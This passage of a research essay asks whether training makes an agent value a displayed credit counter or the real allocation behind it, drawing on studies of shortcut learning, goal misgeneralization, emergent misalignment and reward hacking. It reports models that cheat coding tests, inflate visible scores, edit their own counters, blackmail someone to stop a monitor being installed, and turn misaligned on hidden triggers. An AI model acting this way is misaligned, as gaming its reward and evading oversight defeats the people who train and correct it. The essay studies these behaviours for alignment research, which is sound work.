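| Shah and colleagues | 95% | 100% | only the easier |
| Puli and colleagues | 90% | 100% | mainly the easier |

If a network can learn to rely on an easy feature even when another is more reliable, it should rely on the easy one more often when both are equally reliable, as they are in matched training.

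Puli and colleagues trace their result to the usual training method, which tends towards the smallest weights that separate the classes by a fixed margin. A small weight on the large input is enough to classify nine examples out of ten, and the model can fit the tenth by memorising its noise. They designed loss functions that penalise margins that are too large as well as too small. Training with these reduced reliance on shortcuts in several vision and language tasks, so engineers can change this preference by changing the loss. But the remedy depends on training examples in which the shortcut fails, so it would not work for a matched counter, which never fails during training.

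Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish how reliably a feature predicts the label from its *availability*, meaning how easily a network can extract it. They found that availability had almost no effect on linear models, whereas in the Rescorla-Wagner example a linear model gave the larger input more credit. The two features in the 2023 experiment sometimes disagreed, so one weighting was best, and the linear models came close to it. When two features never disagree, many weightings are equally good, and the size of the inputs can determine which one the model learns.

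Adding a single hidden layer of non-linear units was enough to produce a clear preference for the more available feature. For very wide networks of this kind, Hermann and colleagues derive an approximate rule that the network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product *a*μ, where *a* is the feature's size in the input and μ measures its reliability. A feature that is right 90% of the time has a μ of 1.28, and one that is right 80% of the time has 0.84. The network is therefore more sensitive to the less reliable feature if that feature is more than about 1.5 times as large. When both are equally reliable, the network is always more sensitive to the larger one.

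The same researchers trained an image network on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours predicted the label equally well, and the network favoured whichever object covered more pixels. The font size of the credit counter could therefore affect what the agent learns to pursue.

The counter is not necessarily the easiest thing on the screen to detect. To read it, a network has to recognise each digit and learn that the 2 in 27 is worth more than the 7. A large green banner that appears whenever the scheduler accepts a job might be easier to detect and would carry some of the same information. If so, ease of detection would favour the banner over both the counter and the allocation.

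Availability is hard to measure in advance. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut's measured availability rose with its correlation to the true label, so availability and reliability are not fully separate. When there were several shortcuts, the measure could miss one that the network learned later than another. An engineer who used it to compare the counter with the banner might therefore overlook whichever cue the network learned more slowly.

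### Scoreboards, gems and colour channels

Reinforcement learning agents also pick up whatever is easy to detect. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained agents on 47 levels of the game Sonic the Hedgehog, rewarding them for moving right. Maps of what influenced the network highlighted the scoreboard and timer in the top left corner. The researchers then trained an agent that saw only the scoreboard, and it still reached the full training reward. This is possible because the levels play out the same way each time, so the agent can learn which move to make at each time shown.

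Song and colleagues also trained agents with the scoreboard blacked out and tested them on 11 new levels. The average reward rose by about 10%, from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network design and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another. These gains are two to three times the standard deviation between training runs, which was 40. The agents trained with the scoreboard visible had relied on it at the expense of things that would have helped them in new levels.

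The Sonic agents seem to have used the timer to track their position in the level, not as a number to raise. In Atrey and colleagues' Amidar experiments, random or repeatedly reset scores also harmed the agent's play more than a fixed or steadily falling score did. If the agent had been trying to raise the displayed score, the falling score should have disrupted its play. A simple lookup table from scores to moves does not explain the results either, because a fixed score would make the table useless. The agent may have used the score in some looser way that fixed or steadily falling scores disrupt less.

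Atrey and colleagues also found 46 claims in 11 earlier papers that explained agents' behaviour using maps of what influences a network. Only 3 of these claims had further experimental support.

In one of their maze experiments, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, placed at random. They then tested it in mazes with a red line and a yellow gem, so it could follow either the shape or the colour. The agent went for the yellow gem in 89% of 102 tests, excluding those in which the red line blocked the way to the gem. This could mean that such agents prefer colour to shape, perhaps because colour is directly present in the pixels, while a network has to compute shape from many of them.

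In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) examined this explanation by training more than 1,000 agents. They first noticed that the original test was flawed because the game shrinks each image from 512 × 512 to 64 × 64 pixels before the agent sees it, which made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. They therefore built a simpler maze with clearly visible objects in pure colours. The first agent they trained there still preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

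The agents' apparent preference for colour came from how computers store images. An image has separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is red and green together. An agent can learn to find a yellow line in the red channel, the green channel, or both. An agent that uses the green channel cannot see a red line well but sees a yellow gem clearly, so it appears to prefer colour. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line to the gem, as if they now cared about shape. On a plain black background, roughly half the agents preferred red lines and the rest preferred green ones, although they differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the training mazes.

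The channel explains only part of the result, since an agent's preference for green over red lines accounted for 56% of the variation in its preference for the gem over the red line. There were also rare exceptions, such as the one agent, out of 512 trained to reach a white line, that played skilfully and strongly preferred a white gem over a yellow line.

These results make it doubtful that a trained network uses the same categories as we do. The researchers' categories were "colour" and "shape", but many of the agents had learned something closer to "bright in the red channel" or "bright in the green channel", and which channel an agent used was arbitrary. An agent that seems to pursue the counter may likewise be pursuing bright pixels in one corner of the screen. A test with one display and one trained agent could not distinguish these possibilities. A better test would vary the counter's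 font, colour and position, and repeat the training with many random seeds.

Another maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues shows that an agent can keep relying on an easy cue even when the cue is no longer perfect. The agent had to find cheese that always lay in the upper right corner, and it learned to go to the corner. In later training runs, the researchers placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner. The agents still relied on location until the region was quite large.

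### Larger networks and longer training

How a network's size affects its preference for easy features depends partly on whether the network is made wider or deeper. In experiments by Shah and colleagues, widening networks did not weaken this preference, and networks with 2,000 hidden units still relied on the single simple feature. Hermann and colleagues found that making networks deeper increased their preference for the more available feature.

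Song and colleagues tested the effect of size in a different setting, where agents controlled a simple linear system. The agents received 100 useful inputs and 1,000 others whose relation to the system changed from level to level. Adding layers and widening the network each reduced the gap between training and test performance. Every layer was linear, so the larger networks could represent only what the small one could, and the extra layers changed only which solution gradient descent found. Song and colleagues could measure this benefit because relying on the changing inputs hurt performance in new levels. The experiment therefore does not show that size would also favour a resource over a counter that is always right.

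Longer training may not help either. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, prove that when the initial weights are small, the features of a two-layer network gather early in training around a few directions that do not depend on the size of the hidden layer. For data with a pattern like the odd-or-even rule, the bias towards simple features grew stronger later in training. They suggest that features from the middle of training may transfer best to new situations, and experiments on images support this. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) lists the order of learning among the sources of bias, so early learning can also have a lasting effect on what a network represents.

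All these networks are thousands of times smaller than current language models, so the experiments do not settle what happens at that scale. A larger network can still find the counter as easily as a small one, and under matched training nothing penalises it for relying on the counter. But a larger network is more likely to build a model of the cluster that contains the allocation, which would make the allocation easy to specify. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining has a similar effect, because a model that already captures much of the structure of its data needs fewer additional bits to describe a complex solution.

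## What a pretrained language model brings to the choice

A network that starts from random weights has to learn everything about the counter and the allocation from its training episodes. A language model has already been trained on text about customers who dispute a wrong bank balance and administrators whose quota page shows free space on a full disk. It can explain why nobody can spend $100 just because a faulty app displays it. The model therefore has separate concepts of a balance and of money, or of a quota field and of usable compute, before reinforcement learning begins, and reinforcement learning only has to strengthen the influence of one of them on what the model does.

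This removes much of the counter's advantage in simplicity, because the model can refer to either quantity in a few words. Matched rewards still favour neither, so the outcome may depend on which concept already has more influence in tasks of this kind. That could vary with the wording of the task, the reasons the model writes before it acts, the character its developers trained it to play, and its pretraining text about people and machines in such roles.

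### Two motives behind the same choices

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested whether a model's background can decide between two motives that its training examples never separate. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign trading runs to crews. A clerk could maximise profit by hiring the cheapest crew, or follow a charter that lists skill, recent workload and similar criteria for choosing a crew but never mentions price.

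The researchers first trained two copies of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on documents about this world, such as manuals, audit reports and newspaper articles. One copy's documents described clerks who follow the charter, and the other's described clerks who maximise profit. A third copy, the control, trained on unrelated text. Developers call this stage *midtraining* because it comes between pretraining and training on tasks. All three copies then learned the task by imitating the same 8,192 answers, in which the charter's choice was always the cheapest crew. The researchers tested them on cases in which the charter's choice was not the cheapest.

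| Documents the model had read | Before the matched examples | After the matched examples |
|---|---|---|
| Clerks who follow the charter | 33% charter, 14% cheapest | 90% charter, 7% cheapest |
| Clerks who maximise profit | 19% charter, 30% cheapest | 5% charter, 92% cheapest |
| Unrelated text | 16% charter, 7% cheapest | 37% charter, 55% cheapest |

The remaining answers fitted neither rule. The examples gave no reason to prefer either motive, yet they turned a modest leaning into a strong preference, as we would expect if training strengthens a motive the model already has. But the initial leaning does not always predict the final preference. The control copy chose the charter's crew more often before the examples and the cheapest crew more often afterwards, possibly because comparing prices is easier than applying a rule with several steps.

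None of the studies discussed here trains a language-model agent with a balance that always matches the money it can spend and then separates the two. The charter experiment comes closest, showing that matched examples can produce either of two motives, depending on what the model read earlier. It is weaker evidence about whether a credit agent would pursue the balance or the money, because the charter and profit are independent standards, while a balance is supposed to report money. A model that has learned this might treat a wrong balance as an error to correct rather than something to pursue. The experiment also trained models by imitation, and most of its conditions had only one training run.

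The documents decided the outcome only as long as the examples fit both rules. Baines and colleagues replaced 164 examples, or 2%, with cases in which the rules gave different answers and the example's answer followed the rule that the documents had not taught. The copy trained on charter documents then chose the charter's crew 13% of the time, down from 90%. The copy trained on profit documents chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time, down from 92%, and the charter's crew 38% of the time. Increasing the charter documents from 190 million to a billion tokens (word fragments) raised the 13% only to 17%.

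The change was hard to notice in conversation. After the 164 examples, the charter copy recalled the charter about as well as before, and its stated preference was still for following rules over making a profit. Asking a credit agent whether it wants a high counter or a large allocation would therefore be a poor test.

### The wording of the task

A sentence in the training prompt can also determine which of two traits a model keeps when the traits always appear together in training. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on short maths problems whose answers were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. The model learned both traits and applied them to unrelated questions. When they repeated the training with "You always speak in Spanish" added to every prompt, then tested the model without that sentence, it answered in English, often in capitals.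 When the added sentence was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with almost no capitals.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt works by making the trait less surprising. When a model chooses between two options, training it to imitate one raises that option's score in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives it. Suppose the model would answer in Spanish 1% of the time without the prompt and 95% with it. The prompt reduces the initial push towards Spanish from 0.99 to 0.05. The push towards capitals remains large because the prompt doesn't make them more likely.

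The effect can depend on associations the model has just learned. Tan and colleagues also taught a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish and one called Alice writes in capitals, then trained it on capitalised Spanish answers. The prompt "You are Bob" suppressed Spanish about as well as an explicit instruction, but "You are Alice" was less effective against capitals.

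Training the credit agent with the instruction "keep the counter as high as possible" and removing the instruction later might not leave only a drive for the allocation. The drive for the counter and the drive for the allocation call for exactly the same actions, whereas Spanish and capitals are separate features of an answer. The instruction would account for all of the credit gathering, so it might weaken both drives and leave the agent closer to how it behaved before training.

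In a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) studied a case more like this one. They trained the small model Gemma 2B on maths questions in which the user proposed an answer and the model praised and confirmed it. The user was always right, so the model could have learned either to confirm correct answers or to agree with the user. Ordinary training made it agree with wrong answers too. Adding "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to the training prompts reduced this, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made the instruction much less effective.

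In another of their experiments, a model scored restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. All training reviews that mentioned ambiance had a score of 3 or 4, and all others had 0, 1 or 2. The test reviews reversed this pattern. Describing the pattern in the training prompt prevented most of the accuracy loss that relying on it otherwise caused.

Wichers and colleagues also found that prompts that elicited a behaviour more strongly before training usually suppressed it better. The correlation was 0.57 in two cases, 0.69 in a third and 0.90 in a fourth. In a fifth case, the method did not help because none of the prompts elicited the behaviour. Preliminary results in two settings suggested that the protection weakens with longer training.

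Both of these studies used imitation. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested such prompts with reinforcement learning. They gave Llama-3.3-70B 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, which it could pass by cheating, for example by ending the program before any test ran. Models that learned to cheat also behaved worse in unrelated situations, such as one in which they could blackmail someone to stop the installation of a monitoring system. Researchers call this spread *emergent misalignment*. When the prompt described cheating as acceptable and the reward code stayed the same, the models still learned to cheat, but they scored about as well in those unrelated situations as models that had never cheated. Jose and Stastny note that another group tried to reproduce this benefit on other models and found none.

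### The character and its background

Emergent misalignment is puzzling because a narrower lesson would fit the training data just as well. A model trained to write insecure code, for example, could learn to do only that. One explanation is that a language model plays a character, usually a helpful assistant, and that training on bad behaviour changes the character, which then behaves differently in situations the training never covered.

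Several findings suggest that training can easily reach the general solution. Tan and colleagues cite Turner and colleagues (2025) for the idea that general solutions are more stable than narrow ones. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues produced broad misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B using rank-1 adapters on only nine layers. Such a small change may be enough if the model can already represent a badly behaved character and training only has to make it more likely.

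The model's state before fine-tuning also matters. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's internal activity on test questions before narrow fine-tuning, and could predict from it how misaligned the answers would be afterwards. In the conference version, they also searched for a narrower solution by trying 29 learning schedules on one model and one type of data. None achieved better broad behaviour with an equal or lower training loss.

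Stories and news reports contain characters who resemble both possible credit agents. A miser wants the money itself, while a manager who inflates the quarterly figures wants a good number in the report. If credit-gathering episodes make a model act more like one of them, it may also adopt that character's preference between the resource and the measurement, even though training never tested that preference. The task could influence which character the model adopts. A prompt about quarterly targets and dashboards would probably favor the manager more than a prompt about saving for lean times would.

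A model can also learn different characters for different contexts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to standard questions. When the researchers changed the road trip to a fishing trip in a remark about being bored, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. Adding "in the maritime industry" to a question about making a quick buck raised the rate from 0% to 4.3%.

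The effect was larger with insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% helpful conversation. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to standard questions were misaligned, but the rate was 22.3% when the prompt asked for answers formatted as a Python string. For GPT-4.1, the rates were below 2.1% and 31.2%. Adding a prompt during training that asked for the bad behaviour did not prevent the problem, since later prompts of a similar form could trigger misalignment even if they had the opposite meaning. Training on the model's own answers, or on answers with written reasoning, reduced this effect but did not eliminate it.

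A credit agent could therefore pursue the counter on dashboards like the one it trained with and the allocation elsewhere. An engineer who tested it on a new dashboard could easily miss its drive for the counter.

Small details of the data can also mislead researchers. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to undo emergent misalignment almost at once, but most of this apparent recovery came from a difference in response length. After the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could again switch between good and bad behaviour. A comparison of two credit agents would need similar care, because prompts about counters and allocations may differ in length and style as well as in meaning.

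### Documents that explain what a behaviour means

Pretraining text also describes how AI systems behave, and a model may apply these descriptions to itself. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested this by adding documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI to the training text. According to OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), models trained on documents about good behaviour chose the better action in about 75% of multiple-choice questions, compared with about 60% for models trained on documents about bad behaviour.

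Changing an old association appears to be harder than adding a new one. Jose and Stastny wrote roughly 56,000 documents that presented cheating on tests as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. A model trained on them spoke more favourably of cheating, even under hostile questioning. But after it learned to cheat through reinforcement learning, it behaved worse than models that had not been trained on the documents. Its training runs ended between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined score where higher is worse, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models. The documents may have strengthened the link between cheating and misconduct that they were meant to break.

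A second set of about 19,000 documents linked cheating to a preference for judging actions by their consequences, two things the model had not strongly linked before. After training on the documents and learning to cheat through reinforcement learning, the model cited consequences much more often when explaining its ethical judgements. Neither the documents nor the reinforcement learning had much effect alone. Jose and Stastny describe a similar result by Li and colleagues (2026), who used documents to link cheese preferences with pro-American values. Training a model to have one trait could then bring out the other.

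Pretraining text constantly associates a balance with money, so documents claiming that only the displayed balance matters might change what a credit agent says more than what it pursues. A model's beliefs about an invented unit would be easier to influence. If a model had never heard of "dispatch points", a few thousand documents could probably teach it whether clerks value the points on the screen or what the points can buy. However, Jose and Stastny tested only one model and one set of coding problems, and larger or more specific collections of documents might work better.

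### Reasons written before acting

Many language-model agents write out their reasoning before they act, and training adjusts both the reasoning and the action. Suppose the credit agent sometimes writes "I need credits to spend" and sometimes "I should keep the counter up", and both lead to the same actions. GRPO compares several attempts at a task and calculates each attempt's advantage from reward alone. Neither reason has a higher advantage on average, so training has no systematic effect on how often each appears.

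In a single update, though, one reason can appear more often in successful attempts by chance. Suppose four of eight attempts succeed. The agent gives the counter as its reason in three successes and one failure, and the need to spend in one success and three failures. The update then makes the agent more likely to write about the counter next time, although the reason made no difference to its success. Over many updates, such accidents could leave the agent with one habitual reason. If that reason affects what the agent does when the counter and the allocation disagree, then its drive will be partly a result of chance.

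The reasons a model writes out may also have little influence on what it does. Baines and colleagues trained a version of Gemma 4 that wrote out its reasoning, using reinforcement learning on cases where the charter and profit agreed. In later tests, the copy that had read the charter documents often used the charter to narrow the options, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. The researchers could not tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them. A transcript in which a credit agent writes about usable credits is therefore only weak evidence that the agent wants them.

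### Language feedback for a small maze agent

Researchers had earlier tried to use a language model's knowledge to correct the goals of an agent that lacked such knowledge. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, used Langosco and colleagues' cheese maze, where an agent learns to head for the upper right corner. They trained the agent for two-thirds of the usual 75 million steps and showed 300 of its runs to GPT-4. In 80% of their queries, GPT-4's response included the observation that the training could not distinguish the cheese from its location, and a suggestion to move the cheese around.

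The researchers then ran the agent in mazes with the cheese in random places. GPT-4 compared 1,800 pairs of these runs, and the researchers trained a reward model on its preferences. For the last third of its training, the agent was back in the original mazes and got its reward from this model. The settings differed in how far from the corner the cheese could be during training. In seven of them, the agent later found cheese in new places more often than an ordinarily trained agent did.

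The agent did not improve when the cheese stayed so close to the corner that the two goals were indistinguishable. GPT-4 could distinguish cheese from a corner, and the reward model had learned from runs in which they were apart. But the agent returned to mazes where going to the corner always led to the cheese, so even a correct reward did not favor one goal over the other. A language model that is itself the agent differs because it already has both concepts when matched training begins.

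### Whether reinforcement learning wears the prior away

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats an AI's motives as the result of a prior and selection by reward. It argues that pretraining still has a large influence on current models, partly because they finish training without trying some behaviours that would have earned more reward. This influence should decline as developers use more reinforcement learning. In matched training, however, reward cannot select between the counter and the allocation, so the prior's influence might last longer there.

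OpenAI trained one copy of a model similar in size to o4-mini on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI, and another on 230,000 about badly behaved AI, with about 340 million tokens in each set. Both copies then went through reinforcement learning on maths, coding and reasoning questions, with no safety training. They still behaved differently on questions close to the documents. On more realistic tests the difference mostly disappeared, and the amount of reinforcement learning affected behaviour more than which documents the model had read. Exceptions included a blackmail test, in which the copy trained on documents about well-behaved AI behaved better.

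Baines and colleagues found that a prior can lose influence even when both motives earn the same reward. Under imitation training, the charter documents made Gemma 4 follow the charter 34 percentage points more often than a control model. Under reinforcement learning with no written reasoning, the difference was 8 points, and both models preferred the cheapest crew. Reward cannot explain this preference, because the charter's choice was always the cheapest during training. Comparing prices may be easier than applying the charter when the model has to answer at once. If so, a credit agent under pressure to answer quickly might come to rely on the counter, even though it understands that the counter only reports its allocation.

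Reinforcement learning can also create broad dispositions. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. Behaviour improved on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas the training had not covered, and the gains persisted under adversarial pressure. An agent that had learned in this way to care about real results might also care about its actual credits, even if its counter had always been accurate.

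## When the agent can raise the indicator without the resource

If the counter is an editable file that holds a copy of the allocation, training stays matched only as long as the agent doesn't edit it. A weak agent may not know how, but a more capable agent on the same cluster might learn. Whether training is matched therefore depends on the agent's abilities as well as the environment, and training increases those abilities.

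In the same game, the indicator can match the resource for one agent and not for another. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave several language models a game about watering tomatoes. The visible score counts tomatoes that look watered, and one square on the map makes all of them look watered. A hidden score counts the tomatoes that are actually watered. GPT-5-mini averaged 13.26 on the visible score and 3.41 on the hidden one. Qwen3-235B-Instruct averaged 5.01 on both, as we would expect if it never used the square.

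The indicator can also stop matching the resource partway through training. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, rewarded coding models for passing an incomplete set of tests that contained loopholes. They used a complete set, which did not affect the reward, to measure whether the programs worked. Programs that passed both sets dominated early on. The pass rate on the complete tests then peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and fell to 0.12, while the rate on the incomplete tests climbed to 0.86.

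### What a false reading earns

Suppose the credit agent has probability *p* in each episode of finding a way to edit the counter. Working earns 10 credits per episode. Editing adds 50 to the counter but takes up the whole episode, so the agent earns no credits. An agent with a drive for the counter edits whenever it can, and an agent with a drive for the allocation always works.

| What the code pays for | Drive for the counter | Drive for the allocation | Difference |
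|---|---|---|---|
| gain in the counter | 10 + 40*p* | 10 | +40*p* |
| gain in the allocation | 10 − 10*p* | 10 | −10*p* |

At *p* = 0 both differences are zero, so it doesn't matter which variable the code reads. At *p* = 0.01, a drive for the counter gains 0.4 points per episode if the code reads the counter and loses 0.1 if it reads the allocation. This drive also loses in the base case, where only finished jobs earn reward, because an agent that spends the episode editing finishes none.

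The size of the false gain can matter less than how often it occurs. Suppose that, in a GRPO group of eight attempts, one edits the counter and the other seven each earn 10 credits. The edit gets an advantage of about +2.65 if the reward code reads the counter and −2.65 if it reads the allocation. Because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards in the group, adding 500 to the counter would give the same +2.65. But if each attempt edits the counter with probability *p* = 0.01, only about 8% of groups contain an edit.

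The loss in the second row depends on how long the edit takes. An agent that could edit the counter in one step and then work normally would lose almost nothing, unless the false reading later caused it to make a mistake.

If the code reads the counter, a rare shortcut can still take a long time to win. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* shows why, using an agent that can fail, do the task properly or cheat. Proper work succeeds 80% of the time and cheating always does. Training changes the score of each option in proportion to

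(probability of the option) × (its reward − the average reward).

Suppose failing earns 0, proper work earns 0.8 and cheating earns 1. If the agent starts out failing 89% of the time, working properly 10% and cheating 1%, the average reward is 0.09. Proper work then gains 0.10 × 0.71 = 0.071 and cheating gains 0.01 × 0.91 = 0.009, so training at first strengthens proper work about eight times as fast as cheating. Once the agent has stopped failing and works properly 99% of the time, the average reward is 0.802. Proper work now earns slightly less than average, and training begins to replace it with cheating. The coding models followed a similar course.

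Training in which *p* is zero does not protect against shortcuts that appear later. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) used 1,560 training runs to search for artificial drives that help an agent learn maze tasks. Each drive was a set of needs, and the agent earned extra reward for reducing them. No action in these runs could reset a need directly. With the selected drive, fresh agents solved one of the mazes in 20 out of 20 runs. When Metoyer added an action that set all the needs to zero, they solved it in only 4 out of 20. This drive was built into the reward, not learned by the agent, but a learned drive could pass through matched training in the same way because its weakness would not affect the outcome there.

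### Motives that bring about their own selection

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris apply this kind of reasoning to motives in general. They define a motivation as a pattern that makes the agent favour actions it expects to lead to some outcome. If those actions earn reward, training gives the motivation more influence over the agent's later behaviour. The final mix of motivations also depends on a prior, which covers everything besides reward that makes one motivation more likely than another, including pretraining and simplicity.

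One of their examples is an agent that wants the reward number in a log file to be high. The training code computes the reward, uses it to adjust the network and also stores it in the log. If the agent's best way to raise the logged number is to pass test cases, passing them also raises the reward used in training, so training strengthens the motive. If the agent can edit the log, it can get the high number it wants without raising the reward used in training, so training does not strengthen the motive. Whether training favours the motive therefore depends on what the agent can do.

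The log is like a counter that the reward code does not read. Training can strengthen a drive to raise that counter as long as the agent raises it by finishing jobs, but the drive begins to weaken once the agent starts editing the counter directly. An engineer who watched only the first period would see a drive that training kept rewarding.

Mallen and Shlegeris compare their model loosely to Bayesian inference, in which evidence updates a prior. Taken literally, the comparison implies that matched training leaves the odds between the two drives unchanged, as with the description-length prior. But gradient training can widen the lead of whichever drive starts ahead. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyse an agent that mixes several fixed policies, where training changes only their weights. They prove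 that policies with less than the highest reward eventually vanish, and that among those with the highest reward, whichever starts ahead increases its lead. For two such policies with weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, the logarithm of *w*₁/*w*₂ grows at the rate

(*r*\* − *r̄*)(*w*₁ − *w*₂),

where *r*\* is the highest reward and *r̄* the average. The lead grows fastest while the agent still often fails, and more slowly as the average approaches the maximum.

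Barzdukas and colleagues tested whether a real network behaves like this by training the small model Gemma 3 1B to answer as one of two characters, each about half the time. "Alice" answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and "Bob" did the reverse. Both labels were used with the same questions. After reinforcement learning on label A alone, the model almost always answered as Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on label A and fell from 40% to zero on label B. Training had reinforced Alice's whole policy, including her refusal of B questions, which never affected the reward. Because the researchers deliberately trained the two characters into the model, the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary models contain such alternatives.

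Training would not select against some motives, whichever variable the code read. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes agents that pursue their own selection or something very close to it. One might want high reward in the current episode, another might want each action to lead to high reward, and a third might want to be the version developers deploy. An agent that wanted reward would edit the counter if the code read it, and would leave the counter alone if the code read the allocation.

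Redwood Research gives two reasons why such motives might arise. A single goal that works in every environment gets reinforcement from all of them. Such a goal also needs less reasoning than a plan to earn reward now for the sake of some distant goal, and reasoning that never changes what the agent does in training may gradually disappear. Redwood Research considers this outcome far from certain.

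### How many environments it takes

The first of these reasons suggests that variety in training favours general motives over local habits. The 2026 forum post *Physics of RL* turns this into a mathematical model. In each environment, the agent's expected reward is

*R* = *qS* + (1 − *q*)*L*,

where *q* is the probability that the agent reasons about how to get reward, *S* is what it earns when it does, and *L* is what it earns from habits suited to that environment. Both skills improve with use and can eventually reach the same maximum. In a single environment, the general motive wins if it starts out more successful and the local habits do not catch up too quickly, or if it improves so fast that it overtakes them.

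Progress in one environment can carry over to others. Suppose a tenth of any progress in the general skill carries over to each of 100 other environments, while local habits do not carry over. The general skill then improves up to 1 + 100 × 0.1 = 11 times as fast as it would in one environment, and the local habits improve no faster. With enough environments, the general motive becomes dominant even if it was very rare at first. In the post's simulations, a lower starting probability requires more environments, and the relationship is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot.

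These results depend on the strong assumptions that each attempt uses only one kind of reasoning, the agent trains in all environments at once, transfer effects simply add up, and local skill doesn't help an agent that reasons about reward. One commenter objects that the model leaves out the effort needed to learn each skill. If reasoning about reward only works on top of local skill, the agent might do better to put all its effort into local skill. The commenter also notes that arithmetic transfers between environments too, though it has nothing to do with seeking reward. The post proposes experiments with language models but reports none, so it is a source of hypotheses rather than evidence that variety has this effect.

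The post suggests applying the same analysis to other general motives, which could include a drive for the allocation. If one cluster shows credits as a numeral, another as a dial and a third in a line of text, a habit of raising one particular display will not carry over between clusters, but wanting credits that the scheduler accepts will. Varying the format could therefore discourage an attachment to one display. But a language model can recognise a balance in any format, so a drive to make the reported balance high would carry over just as well as a drive for credits the scheduler accepts.

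### Spending from an empty account

An agent that has to use the resources it gathers will sometimes test its counter against them, even if engineers don't set up the test. If it edits the counter to 100 while its allocation is 0, the scheduler rejects its next job and the agent loses the reward for finishing it. The effect on the agent's drive depends on which action training discourages as a result.

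Suppose the value function's estimate rises with the counter, from 2.0 before the edit to 2.9 after it. With γ at 0.999, the error δ for the edit is about +0.9, so training strengthens the edit although it brought no reward. When the agent tries to spend and the scheduler refuses the job, the estimate falls back to 2.0, and δ for that attempt is about −0.9. If training used these one-step errors alone, it would teach the agent to edit the counter and avoid spending.

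Proximal policy optimization usually passes later errors back to earlier actions, and a common setting shrinks them by about 5% per step. If the agent tries to spend immediately after the edit, the two errors almost cancel, leaving the edit with an advantage of about 0.04. If 20 steps pass in between, the edit's advantage is about 0.55. GRPO gives every action in an attempt the same advantage, so when the attempt earns less than the others, the edit gets a negative advantage along with everything else the agent did.

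With more experience, the value function should learn that edited credits are worthless, but only if the network can distinguish an edited 27 from an earned one. An agent that remembers the edit can learn the difference, but an agent without memory sees the same screen in both cases and can only lower its estimate for both.

Even then, the agent could learn to want only credits it can spend, or it could learn to keep the counter high and check with the scheduler before starting a job. If editing is quick and checking is reliable, both kinds of agent finish the same number of jobs. The final choice between the two buttons, when no jobs are left, would distinguish them.

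Spending also tests only the credits that the agent needs. If the counter shows 100, the allocation is 30 and the day's jobs cost 20, every job runs. An acquisitive drive shows up as gathering more credits than the agent needs, and the agent never tries to spend the extra ones. Failed purchases are therefore most likely to correct the drive when the agent regularly uses nearly all of its allocation and spends credits soon after gathering them.

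A failed purchase in effect penalizes false credits, and an experiment in *Satisfied, Not Solving* suggests that a small penalty may not be enough to deter them. Metoyer (2026) gave agents in a maze three needs, for new views, picking things up and opening doors. The needs grew over time, and the agent earned extra reward whenever they fell. Any later rise reduced its reward, so the agent could never earn more than 0.75 from its needs in an episode. In the settings with a reset button, solving the maze offered a total of at least 1.46 on all 200 layouts that Metoyer checked. The best strategy was to press the button once or twice and then solve the maze.

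The agents did not find this strategy. They learned to solve the maze in 2 of 80 runs with the button and in 71 of 80 without it. Their behaviour with the button stayed close to random, so it would be misleading to say that they had become attached to it. In one setting they pressed it on about 6% of steps, compared with 14% for random actions.

Metoyer then charged for each press in that setting.

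| Cost per press | Runs that solved the maze |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 |
| 1 | 20 of 20 |

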